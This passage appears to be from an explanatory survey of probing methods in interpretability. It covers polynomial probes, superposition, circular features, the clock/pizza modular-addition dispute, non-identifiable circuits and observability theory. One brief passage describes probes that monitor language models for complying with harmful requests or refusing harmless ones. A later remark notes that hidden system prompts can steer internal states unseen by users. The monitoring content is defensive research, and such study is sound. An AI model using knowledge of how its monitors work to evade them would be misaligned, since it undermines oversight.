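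These changes of coordinates are called affine. Lee and Kondor argue that if a family of probes contains one that works on the first network, it should also contain one that gives the same scores on the second. They consider families made up of all weighted sums of a finite list of continuous functions. Apart from the family that contains only the zero function, the families that meet this requirement for every affine change are exactly the polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes are the polynomials of degree one, and degree two adds all squares and products of activations.

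Raising a polynomial probe's degree by one lets it separate some classes that it could not separate before. Lee and Kondor tested this with 2N points around a circle with alternating labels, which for N = 2 is the exclusive-or problem. Separating the labels requires a polynomial that changes sign 2N times around the circle, but a polynomial of degree N − 1 can change sign at most 2N − 2 times. For every N from 2 to 8, probes of degree N − 1 scored at chance, while probes of degree N scored between 0.985 and 0.995.

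The theorem doesn't cover small neural networks of a fixed size. They also survive affine changes, since their first layer can absorb the change, but adding two of them generally gives a larger network. Lee and Kondor prove the symmetry only for the final layer, and they note that the middle layers may have different symmetries.

A full quadratic probe on 4,096 activations has about 8.4 million weights, far too many for most probing datasets. Lee and Kondor therefore use low-rank quadratic probes, which in the simplest case multiply two weighted sums, (u·h)(v·h). They tested these probes on subject–verb agreement in English. A subject and verb agree in number if both are singular or both are plural, which is an exclusive-or across two tokens. Lee and Kondor applied 30 linear probes to each word and predicted agreement from the 60 scores.

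| AUROC for agreement | Pythia 70M | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.733 | 0.740 | 0.755 |
| Full quadratic | 0.819 | 0.855 | 0.872 |
| Low-rank quadratic | 0.901 | 0.930 | 0.955 |

The low-rank probe beat the linear one by 16.8 to 20.0 points, and it beat probes on the raw activations of both words by 20 to 32 points. The full quadratic probe can represent everything the low-rank one can, but it overfitted, with an AUROC of at least 0.995 on its training data. When data are limited, a more powerful probe can therefore miss a pattern that a simpler one finds.

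The same pattern occurs in safety monitoring, because complying with a harmful request and refusing a harmless one are both mistakes. Lee and Kondor detect these mistakes from two scores, one for the request and one for the response, and report an AUROC of 0.976 for the low-rank probe and 0.906 for the linear one. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) also proposes polynomial probes for monitoring, partly so that a monitor can use more computation on difficult inputs.

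### How powerful should a probe be?

The agreement result does not show that Pythia computes agreement. The model may represent only each word's grammatical number, while the probe does the multiplication. Researchers disagree about how much computation a probe should be able to do.

People who prefer weak probes want any success to be due to the network rather than the probe. Imagine a network that reads two handwritten digits and reports whether they are the same. A flexible probe might predict the answer at an early layer, where the network has only recognised each digit, because the probe can do the comparison itself. A linear probe would stay near chance until the network had compared the digits, so it gives a better idea of where in the network the comparison happens.

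People who prefer strong probes want failure to be informative, but in the puzzle, a linear probe scored at chance on a feature that the network encoded almost perfectly. *Pareto Probing* (2020) cites the further objection that most networks are not trained to make information linearly separable, so it would be foolish to expect it. Pimentel and colleagues also reject the distinction between extracting a property from the activations and learning the task, because in terms of information, both use the activations to reduce uncertainty about the label.

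A probe with unlimited power and data would almost never fail, even on an untrained network, so its success would not show what a network had learned. But making the probe as weak as possible is not a good rule either, because the rest of the network is nonlinear and may use information that a linear probe cannot read.

It is better to measure what the network itself could extract. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) propose in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* that a probe should have the same form as the component that reads the activations. They built a probe like an attention head, which gives a weight to each pair of words. They trained it to predict syntax trees, which show which word each word depends on. They estimated that an English sentence carries 31.2 bits of information about its tree, and the probe extracted 28.0 bits from BERT's activations. A more constrained probe,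 which had to treat the relation between two words as symmetrical, extracted only 23 bits, so it underestimated what an attention head could use.

BERT's attention heads did not compute weights that closely resembled syntax trees. The probe measures what a head could extract with the right weights, which is an upper limit on what it does extract.

This standard makes null results easier to interpret. If a linear probe fails and a probe shaped like the next component succeeds, the network could use the property from that point on, though it may not have computed the property yet. If both fail on a test with enough data, this is good evidence that the next component cannot use the property there. If only a much larger neural network succeeds, we learn little about the model. Barez and colleagues advise caution even when a small neural network succeeds where a linear probe failed.

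### Why linear probes work so often

Despite these ways to fail, linear probes have worked for many properties. Those in the survey by Lee and colleagues include sentiment, grammatical number, political perspective, refusal and the release dates of books.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, attribute this to the transformer's architecture. An attention head moves information between tokens by multiplying vectors by a fixed matrix, and the output layer also uses a fixed matrix. Such a matrix cannot read "France" from one direction in one sentence and from another in the next, so any feature it reads must occupy the same directions in every context. As evidence, they compared the vectors for country names with those for descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In 91.5% of Llama-3-8B's attention heads, the names were more similar to descriptions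 of the same country than to those of other countries.

The argument explains less than its title suggests, because the theorem covers only features that a linear map can read. It shows that these features must have a stable location, but not that most features are linearly readable. MLP layers also apply a nonlinear function after their weighted sums, and two ReLU neurons are enough to detect whether a and b match. The architecture therefore allows nonlinear encodings of any information that only the MLPs use.

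An experiment by Saurez and colleagues supports the more modest claim that a network without a linear output layer may develop a linearly readable encoding, but doesn't have to. They trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with an MLP in place of its linear output layer. The network reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the activations that fed the MLP reached about 20%. With some random seeds, the network arranged the numbers in circular patterns, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded too.

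This suggests that encodings should be most linear just before the output. But Lee and colleagues point out that experiments usually find the clearest linear encodings in the middle layers, and nobody has fully explained why.

### Superposition

Even if a network stores every feature as a direction, a linear probe may not be able to read them all. Networks seem to need more features than they have dimensions, and can store them by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate two claims that people often merge. Linear representation means the activations are a sum of feature directions, h = z₁a₁ + … + z_m a_m, where zᵢ is the strength of feature i. Linear accessibility means a weighted sum of the activations can recover each zᵢ.

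A network's activations can contain information that a linear probe cannot find. Suppose three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½), and exactly one of them is active at a time. The activations always determine which one it is. But the third vector is halfway between the other two, so its score on any linear probe is the average of theirs, and no threshold can separate it from both. The product of the two coordinates does identify it, since it is ¼ for the third feature and 0 for the others.

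Spacing the three directions 120 degrees apart would solve this problem. With many features active at once, however, no arrangement is good enough. A probe b for feature i returns

b·h = zᵢ(b·aᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(b·aⱼ) over all other features j

The last term is interference from the other features. Each of them adds little to it when the probe's direction is nearly orthogonal to that feature's direction, even if the features' directions are not orthogonal to each other. In the toy network of width three, the probe (1, −1, 0) met this condition because it was orthogonal to the direction for formality. But small overlaps add up when many features are active.

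Garg and colleagues calculate how many dimensions a layer needs to store m features if at most k are active at once. For linear readouts, k² log m dimensions are enough, up to a constant factor, and any arrangement needs at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k). Nonlinear methods need only about k log(m/k). Because m appears only inside a logarithm, linear probes can read far more features than a layer has dimensions, as long as few are active at once. The lower limit also holds for yes-or-no features, and adding a bias and a nonlinear function to the probe's output hardly helps.

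*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) puts numbers into these formulas. With a million features and 100 active at once, nonlinear recovery takes about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000, while a typical model has 4,096. With only 10 active, the formula for linear recovery gives about 500. These figures ignore unknown constant factors, and nobody knows how many features a real model has active at once, so we can't tell from them whether linear probes should fail in practice. They do suggest that failures are more likely on texts that involve many features at once.

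Superposition can also make a probe fail only on new data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues consider a training set in which features 1 and 2 sometimes occur together, as do 2 and 3, but 1 and 3 never do. A linear probe can be perfect on this data and fail when 1 and 3 appear together, because it was never trained to cancel the interference between them. The probed feature is still in the activations, and nonlinear methods that assume few active features can recover it if the feature directions are known.

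### Circles and curves

Some features are not single directions. Lee and colleagues describe a recurrent network that stores a token's position in concentric layers, so the size of the vector matters, much as in the puzzle. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds that when language models represent an estimated mean, their activations lie along a curve. The best probe direction rotates along this curve, so one direction is not enough. Kutluozen and colleagues propose linear tests for a linear world model, and acknowledge that a property encoded faithfully along a curve would score low on them.

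The best-known case comes from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), which found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to add days.

If a network represents the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle, a linear probe can read some properties of the day but not others. A straight line can separate any single day, or any run of neighbouring days such as the weekend, from the rest, but no line separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four. A linear probe for the number of the day, from 1 to 7, cannot exceed an R² of 0.66, even though the position on the circle determines the day exactly.

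The circle may also be less continuous than it looks. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) drew a smooth closed curve through Llama-3.1-8B's average activations for the seven days of the week, then moved an activation along it at constant speed. The model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. In ordinary web text, the activations formed seven clusters with empty gaps between them. The days therefore seem to be seven separate states that happen to form a ring. This fits the linear representation hypothesis more easily than a continuous circle would, since each day could count as a feature with its own direction.

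If the ring were continuous, Monday evening might lie between Monday and Tuesday. The time of day did move the activations in that direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as phrases such as "very rainy" moved them, while neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. Gupta and colleagues found that 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the ring, mostly along a single direction. Moving the activation halfway to the next day barely changed the hour the model predicted, but moving it equally far out of the plane, in the direction that separates late from early, shifted the prediction by one to two hours. A probe confined to the ring would have missed the time of day, which the model encodes almost linearly elsewhere.

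## Can different computations give the same readings?

Two networks can compute the same answers in different ways and still get the same scores on a probe for the answer. Exclusive-or is again the smallest example. This time the inputs a and b are each 0 or 1, and the answer is 1 if they differ.

Suppose each network has two hidden units, each of which outputs 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the OR/AND network, the units compute "a or b" (a + b > ½) and "a and b" (a + b > 1½), and the output is the OR unit minus the AND unit. In the difference network, the units compute "a and not b" (a − b > ½) and "b and not a" (b − a > ½), and the output is their sum.

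| a | b | OR/AND network: hidden units | Difference network: hidden units | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

A linear probe for the answer is perfect on both hidden layers, and with suitable weights it gives the same score on both for every input.

A probe for "a and b" distinguishes the two networks. It is perfect on the OR/AND network, where it only has to copy one unit. In the difference network, the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) produce the same hidden state, so no readout of any kind can separate them. The best possible accuracy there is 75%, the same as always outputting "no". A probe for "a and not b" gives the opposite result, because the OR/AND network produces the same hidden state for (0, 1) and (1, 0).

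An extra reading can therefore distinguish two computations if the researcher knows both candidates and chooses a quantity that only one of them preserves. In a transformer, a and b may still be in the residual stream after the layer has run. If they are, a + b − 1½ detects "a and b" there in both networks, so the test works only on the hidden units. The test also fails on a network that has all four hidden units but ignores two of them, because every probe is then perfect whichever pair the output uses.

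The choice of computation can also affect behaviour on inputs other than the original four, which no record of those four could show. If a and b are both 0.4, the OR/AND network outputs 1, because their sum is between ½ and 1½, while the difference network outputs 0.

### Moore's theorem

In 1956 Edward Moore studied this question for machines with a finite number of states and a fixed rule that gives the next state from the current state and the input. The experimenter chooses the inputs and sees only the outputs. Moore proved that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, other machines would have produced the same record, although some further experiment would tell them apart from the original.

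Suppose a lamp switches between on and off at every press of a button, and someone presses the button 1,000 times. A machine with two states could produce this record. So could a larger machine that counts the presses and stops switching after the thousandth. If the lamp switches again on the next press, that rules out this larger machine, but not one that stops switching later.

Fields (2012) explains in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* that finite observations can put a lower bound on the number of states a system has, but never an upper bound. In one of Fields's examples, a Geiger counter typically shows 3 counts per second both one metre from a cobalt source and two metres from a caesium source four times as strong. An observer with no other instrument can't tell which source is there.

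The theorem assumes that the experimenter doesn't know a limit on the number of states. If the experimenter knows that a machine has at most n states, and can restart it at will, they can work out how it will respond to any sequence of inputs by trying every sequence of up to 2n − 1 inputs. For a lamp with at most two states, three presses are enough.

A neural network runs on a computer with finite memory, so its number of possible states has a known limit, but that limit is far too large to help. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁰² possible prompts of 20 tokens. The theorem therefore fairly describes the position of someone who has only a finite record of a network's outputs. This remains true if the record includes probe scores, because they can count as further outputs. But someone who has the weights can study the rule itself, which Moore's experimenter could not.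 Fields also stresses that people can still build a model from observations and test it, although the theorem means that the observations cannot show that the model is complete.

### What identical outputs imply about the last layer

If two language models agree on every input, their last layers must be closely related. We have seen that an invertible change of coordinates in a network's final activations need not change its outputs. Lee and Kondor prove a converse. Suppose two models compute their output scores as Λh(x) and Λ′h′(x), where h(x) and h′(x) each contain d numbers. Assume that

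- the scores are equal for every input x,
- the activations h(x) for different inputs span all d dimensions, and
- both output matrices have rank d.

Then there is exactly one invertible matrix B such that h′(x) = Bh(x) for every x.

The proof starts from the fact that a matrix of rank d loses no information about the d numbers it multiplies. A linear map can therefore recover the second model's activations from its scores. The first model has the same scores, and they are a linear function of its activations. Composing these two linear maps gives B, and the spanning assumption makes B invertible. If the output layers have biases, the relation may also include a constant shift. If the scores agree only approximately, the relation between the activations is also approximate, with an error that depends on the output matrices.

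So every linear probe on one model's last layer has a counterpart on the other's that gives the same score for every input. Linear probes on the last layer cannot show that the two models reached their answers differently, no matter how many someone fits.

The exclusive-or networks show why the rank matters. Their outputs are identical, but no map of any kind turns one network's hidden states into the other's, because each network gives the same hidden state to two inputs that the other distinguishes. One output score is not enough to determine two hidden activations. The rank assumption is more plausible for language models, which have many more output scores than activations in the last layer.

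The theorem does not determine what the earlier layers compute. One model might look up a memorised answer while the other calculates the answer, and the two could have different numbers of layers. Real models also rarely agree exactly, so the theorem describes an ideal case.

### How many explanations fit one network?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to go beyond probes by stating which algorithm a network runs and which of its parts carry it out. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's tests single out one explanation, a property they call identifiability, a term from statistics. To check, they trained networks small enough to search exhaustively, or nearly so, for alternative explanations.

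Their main example is a network that computes exclusive-or with two hidden layers of three units each. They found 85 perfect circuits, which are parts of the network that still give the right answer on every input when everything else is removed. For each circuit, they then listed the ways to interpret every unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with its activations. There were 535.8 ways per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

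They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two logical formulas for exclusive-or. For each formula, they searched for groups of units whose values could represent its intermediate steps. They tested each candidate by changing those values and checking that the network's output changed as the formula predicts. They found 159 assignments of units to steps with a perfect score, including some for each formula. The search covered only two of the 56 such formulas of the depth they considered.

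The counts grew quickly with the size of the network.

| Median number of explanations per network | 2 units per hidden layer | 5 units per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from circuits | 38 | 910,000 |
| Starting from formulas | 8 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid assignment of a formula to units, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

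These totals probably overstate how much the explanations differ, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they only place the same algorithm in different units. Adding one unnecessary connection to a circuit can therefore produce a new explanation. A more worrying result is that two different formulas passed the intervention test perfectly in the same network. This may be less common in large models trained on varied data, where an explanation has to fit many more cases than the four inputs of exclusive-or. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear at scale, but they think this would have to be demonstrated.

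One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts what the network will do or helps people control it. When critics said that one method for locating variables inside networks can activate normally dormant pathways, and so misrepresent how the network works, the method's defenders answered that its explanations still allow prediction and control.

Another reply is that science often has several explanations of the same thing. Some of them answer different questions or describe different levels of detail, but Méloux and colleagues held the question and the level of detail fixed in the counts above. A better comparison is the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities and make identical predictions.

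Both replies seem right when the rival explanations give the same answer in every case that matters. The two versions of mechanics do this, but the two accounts of exclusive-or give different answers when both inputs are 0.4. If two explanations of the same network give different answers for an unfamiliar input, at least one is wrong about that input, and people often want explanations for unfamiliar inputs.

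People who want a unique explanation could add stricter tests. Preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in these experiments, and one extra unit is a weak reason to reject an alternative. Méloux and colleagues think it is more promising to require that an explanation cover the network's whole state and give a causal reason for leaving out any part.

### The clock and the pizza

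Researchers can also disagree about whether two networks run different algorithms. The best-known dispute concerns modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59 and concluded that the transformers use at least two algorithms.

Both algorithms place each number n on a circle at the angle wn, where w = 2πk/59 for some whole number k. The "clock" algorithm adds the two angles. On a 12-hour dial, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The sum is 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or one o'clock. A network that stores angles as cosines and sines has to multiply to do this, because

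cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Attention can supply the multiplication.

The "pizza" algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points, which requires only addition. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies inside the circle at 15°, and doubling that angle gives 30°, which is one o'clock. If the midpoint lay on the opposite side of the centre, at 195°, doubling would give 390°, which is also one o'clock. A network can approximately double an angle with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

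The pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. This weakness shows up in the score that each algorithm gives to a candidate answer c:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The networks use several circles with different values of k, so pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

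Both kinds of network can reach perfect accuracy and both store their inputs on circles, so neither their answers nor a probe for the input numbers would tell them apart. Zhong and colleagues distinguished them using the extra factor in the pizza formula, which depends on a − b. They measured how much the correct answer's score still varies among pairs with the same a − b, as a fraction of its overall variation. A low value suggests that the network uses the pizza formula. The fraction was 0.17 for a network with constant attention and 0.85 for one with ordinary attention. For the network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the output scores from a single circle, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

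Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with mixtures of constant and ordinary attention, and found a fairly sharp switch from one algorithm to the other. But only about a third of their one-layer networks stored numbers on circles. The researchers left the other networks' arrangements for later study.

Other researchers have since argued that the clock and the pizza are one algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Each group of neurons favours answers at regular intervals, about four apart for one group in a pizza network. Together, groups with different intervals pick out a single answer. The paper finds this pattern in both kinds of network, despite their differences in detail.

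Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and conclude that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They trained hundreds of networks and also examined two that Zhong and colleagues released. In networks of both kinds, the input to a first-layer neuron is approximately the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, usually with nearly equal phases. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that if the phases are exactly equal, a group of such neurons depends only on the midpoint. In both released networks, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance in a group of these neurons, and the activations filled a disc, as expected if the networks use the pizza algorithm.

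A linear probe could help settle this question. Averaged over all pairs, cos(w(a + b)) is uncorrelated with any quantity that depends on a alone or b alone, so a probe that predicts it from the neurons' inputs would have an R² of 1 if the network had already added the angles, but 0 if it had only the midpoint. A high score would still be hard to interpret, because the summed angle might account for the last 1% of the variance, and a probe with large weights could recover it from there.

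The differences Zhong and colleagues measured are still real. When they kept only the three main circles, the pizza network's accuracy fell to 91.4%, while the clock network's stayed at 100%. The dispute is therefore partly about how similar two computations have to be to count as the same algorithm. Zhong and colleagues identify the pizza algorithm by the pattern in its output scores, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compare the shapes that the activations form. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) also points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling of the angle by listing the layer's outputs for every possible input, without working out how the layer doubles it.

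### Orbits and forces

Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a gravitational force. A network that predicts orbits accurately could be using something like either approach. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further (fine-tuned it) to output the force on each planet.

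The fine-tuned model's forces did not follow Newton's law, under which force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for formulas to fit the model's outputs on five samples of solar systems. It found a different nonsensical formula for each sample. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When they gave a predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search on its outputs found Newton's law every time.

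Vafa and colleagues chose fine-tuning partly because an ordinary probe cannot show which description of the state a network uses when several are readable from its activations. Unlike the probes discussed so far, their main test, which they call an inductive bias probe, fine-tunes the network many times on small artificial datasets whose labels depend only on the true state. A network that relies on that state should then give similar outputs for inputs in similar states, but the orbit predictor mostly did not.

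Vafa and colleagues got a similar result for Othello, although linear probes can read the board almost perfectly from a network trained on the game. On a scale where 1 means that the fine-tuned network always treats move sequences leading to the same board alike, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 and an untrained one scored 0.71. When they fine-tuned models to output the board, the predicted boards were often wrong but still allowed the same legal moves as the true ones. The models seem to group boards by which moves are legal next, which is a coarser description than the board itself.

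*The Observer Effect in World Models* repeats the orbit experiment and attributes the original result to the fine-tuning. Its test, PhyIP, fits a single linear probe to the network's activations and leaves the network unchanged. The table shows how well three methods predicted force on 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range.

| Method | Correlation with true force | Average percentage error |
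|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw inputs | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network (PhyIP) | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

A formula fitted to the probe's outputs contained the correct 1/r² term, plus a term that does not belong in Newton's law. The paper attributes the failure of fine-tuning to the data, in which every example had the same star mass, so the network could fit the examples without preserving everything it had learned. Its deeper layers changed most, and individual neurons there tracked speed and distance less closely than before.

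Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was. On simulations of supernovae, the original networks predicted the next state poorly, and linear probes for energy had correlations of about 0.2 or less. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71. Since the original networks had so little readable information about energy, the fine-tuned networks probably learned most of it from the new labels.

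Both results may be correct, because the two tests measure different things. Fine-tuning measures what a network learns from a small amount of new data, which depends on the data and the training method as well as on what the network already represents. PhyIP measures whether a fixed weighted sum of the existing activations can give the force. The force could be readable from a network that does not build on it when it learns a new task. Neither test shows that the network uses the force to predict the next position.

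The PhyIP result is also weaker evidence that the network has learned Newton's law than it first appears. The force is a simple function of distance and mass, so a small nonlinear model fitted to the raw inputs would be a stricter baseline than the linear one in the table.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on orbits and varied how many past positions the models received as input. They fitted linear probes for the force and for the size and shape of the ellipse, and reported the best layer for each.

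| Positions the network can see | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the network given two positions calculates forces and that the network given 100 fits an ellipse. The ellipse-fitting network makes better long-range predictions, so the network that calculates forces could not be identified by accuracy alone.

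If this interpretation is right, a probe can predict force with an R² of about 0.9 from a network that never calculates force. PhyIP's correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83. The networks and test data differ, so the comparison is rough, but a score of that size isn't enough to tell whether a network uses Newton's method or Kepler's.

Liu and colleagues also suggest that the orbit predictor represented positions poorly even before it was fine-tuned. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the model had to learn which bins were close together. In the released model, a linear probe could recover a bin's position from its token vector with an R² of only 0.86. Such a distorted representation would make it hard for the model to calculate distances, and therefore forces, although it might store positions more accurately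 in a nonlinear form.

The evidence that Liu and colleagues' own networks use two methods is the gap between probe scores of 0.9 and 0.999. In their simulations, two successive positions determine both the force and the ellipse, so each network unsurprisingly scores fairly well on the other's quantities. The gap is still large, because the unexplained variance falls from about 10% to 0.1%. But Liu and colleagues knew both candidate methods in advance, and they acknowledge that probing requires knowing what to look for, so their scores cannot rule out a third method that nobody has thought to test.

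## Can many small readings be combined to recover the computation?

One probe on one token reads a single direction out of thousands, but a researcher can combine readings from many layers and tokens. In engineering and physics, a series of readings from one sensor is sometimes enough to work out the full state of a system, and mathematicians have proved when this is possible.

### Observability

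Consider an object moving along a line at constant velocity. Its state consists of two numbers, position p and velocity v, and every second it changes by the rule

(p, v) → (p + v, v)

Suppose an object moves at constant velocity and a sensor reports only its position. If the sensor reads 3 metres now and 5 metres a second later, the velocity is 2 metres per second, and the observer knows the whole state. This works because later positions depend on the velocity. If the sensor instead reports only the velocity, it reads 2 metres per second every time, and the object could be anywhere. More readings don't help, because the position never affects later velocities.

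Repeating the velocity reading adds nothing because the reading is closed, meaning that each value predicts the next. The position reading is not closed, and the part of the second reading that the first does not predict reveals the velocity.

Control theorists call a system observable if its readings over time determine its state. Rudolf Kálmán introduced the idea around 1960, along with a test for linear systems. Suppose the state x has n numbers, each step multiplies it by a matrix A, and the reading is a weighted sum cx, where c is a row of weights. The successive readings cx, cAx, cA²x, … are then all weighted sums of the numbers in the starting state. The system is observable exactly when the n rows c, cA, …, cAⁿ⁻¹ are linearly independent, meaning the matrix they form has rank n. Later rows are weighted sums of these n, so taking more readings cannot raise the rank.

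| Sensor | c | cA | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Velocity | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |

A direction is invisible to the whole series only if every row gives zero for it. A single reading leaves all but one dimension invisible, but in an observable system every such direction affects some later reading. Recovering only one quantity, fx, requires even less, because f only has to be a weighted sum of the rows.

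The rank test does not account for noise. If each position reading has an independent error of about 1 metre, two readings a second apart give the velocity to within about 1.4 metres per second. With readings a tenth of a second apart, the error is about 14 metres per second, although the rank is still 2.

### Takens's theorem

Kálmán's test applies to linear systems with a known rule. In 1981 Floris Takens proved a result for nonlinear systems whose rule the observer does not know. The observer records one number s at regular intervals and keeps the latest k values:

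(s now, s one interval ago, …, s k − 1 intervals ago)

If the system's states fill a smooth set of dimension m, and k is at least 2m + 1, then for typical systems and typical measurements this list determines the state. The list also changes over time as the state does, up to a smooth change of coordinates. *State-Space Reconstruction* (2007), a set of research notes, points out that the readings can't identify the original coordinates, because smoothly relabelling the hidden states would leave every reading the same.

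*Stabilizing Embedology* (Eftekhari, Yap and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the Lorenz system, whose three variables trace a path shaped like a butterfly's wings. Plotting just one of the variables against its earlier values also produces a butterfly shape.

The number 2m + 1 comes from geometry. A closed loop drawn on paper may cross itself, and at the crossing two different states have the same list of readings. A small nudge usually moves the crossing without removing it. In three dimensions a small nudge separates the strands, so three readings are enough for a loop, where m is 1. *A probabilistic Takens theorem* (Barański, Gutman and Śpiewak, 2018) proves that any k greater than m is enough if the observer accepts ambiguity on a set of states with probability zero. In a figure of eight on paper, for example, only the crossing point is ambiguous.

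Barański and colleagues start from a version of the theorem that assumes a bounded set of states and a deterministic rule that never sends two states to the same successor. It also requires that few states repeat after a short time. If an orbit repeats after exactly one interval, all k values are equal, so the extra ones add no information.

The measurement must also be typical, which excludes a sensor that always reads the same number. A sensor can meet this condition and still make recovery very sensitive to error. In the constant-velocity example, a velocity sensor whose reading also includes 0.01 times the position passes the rank test, but calculating the position from two such readings multiplies their errors by about 14,000.

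The same problem affects Takens's theorem. Eftekhari and colleagues explain that the theorem guarantees different lists for different states, but two distant states can have lists so similar that a little noise makes them hard to tell apart. They prove that the lists approximately preserve distances between states under certain conditions. The number of values needed grows in proportion to the dimension for fairly predictable systems. When a system is very unpredictable, adding older values can quickly stop helping much, and even a long list may be unreliable.

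Outside input is another difficulty, because the readings then depend on the input as well as the state. *Delay Embeddings for Forced Systems. II. Stochastic Forcing* (Stark, Broomhead and Davies, 2003) notes that many real systems have such input and proves versions of the theorem that allow it. *Delay embedding in the presence of dynamical noise* (Muldoon, Broomhead and colleagues, 1998) proves another version for systems that receive random shocks, but that version needs several signals instead of one.

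The reconstruction is harder in high dimensions. A system whose states vary in 100 dimensions calls for 201 values, which is manageable. But learning its behaviour from examples requires earlier examples of similar states, and splitting each of the 100 dimensions in half gives about 10³⁰ regions. *Interdisciplinary application of nonlinear time series methods* concludes that none of these theorems is formally applicable in practice, although they help explain why reconstruction often works.

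### What carries over to a transformer

In a transformer, a series of readings can be taken across layers or across tokens. The rank test extends to layers that apply different maps. If the layers were linear, with matrices M₁, M₂ and so on, a probe w after the second layer would read the starting vector with weights M₁ᵀM₂ᵀw. But one probe after each of 32 layers gives at most 32 independent directions in a 4,096-dimensional space. Many of these would nearly coincide if the probes used similar weights, because each layer only adds to the residual stream. Real layers are also nonlinear, and attention brings in other tokens' vectors, which act as outside input to the vector under study.

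As a model processes text token by token, every word from a user is outside input. When the model continues a text by itself, always choosing the most probable token, it receives no outside input, and its state is the text so far. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (2024) analyses whether someone who sees only the text can determine this state. They generally can if there is no system prompt (the developer's instructions, which users usually do not see). With a system prompt, different internal trajectories can produce the same visible text, and in some cases the provider can control which one occurs without the user knowing.

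Someone with the weights and the full text can compute the state directly but still lacks a short description of what the activations do. Takens's theorem does not provide one, because it recovers the state only up to a change of coordinates and does not identify which coordinates are meaningful.

The theorem seems to apply more naturally to the network's own task of predicting a process from a history of narrow readings. *Delay Embedding Theory of Neural Sequence Models* (2024) treats transformers in this way, and *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (2025) examines whether attention builds lists of delayed values when a network sees only part of a system's state. However, text is partly random, so even an ideal predictor often cannot determine the hidden state and can only assign a probability to each possibility.

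### Belief states

Researchers call these probabilities a belief state. Suppose a process repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a random bit. It is always in one of three hidden states, depending on whether it is about to produce the 0, the 1 or the random bit. A predictor is given the pattern but not the position in it where the sequence begins.

| Tokens seen | About to produce 0, 1, R | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
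|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

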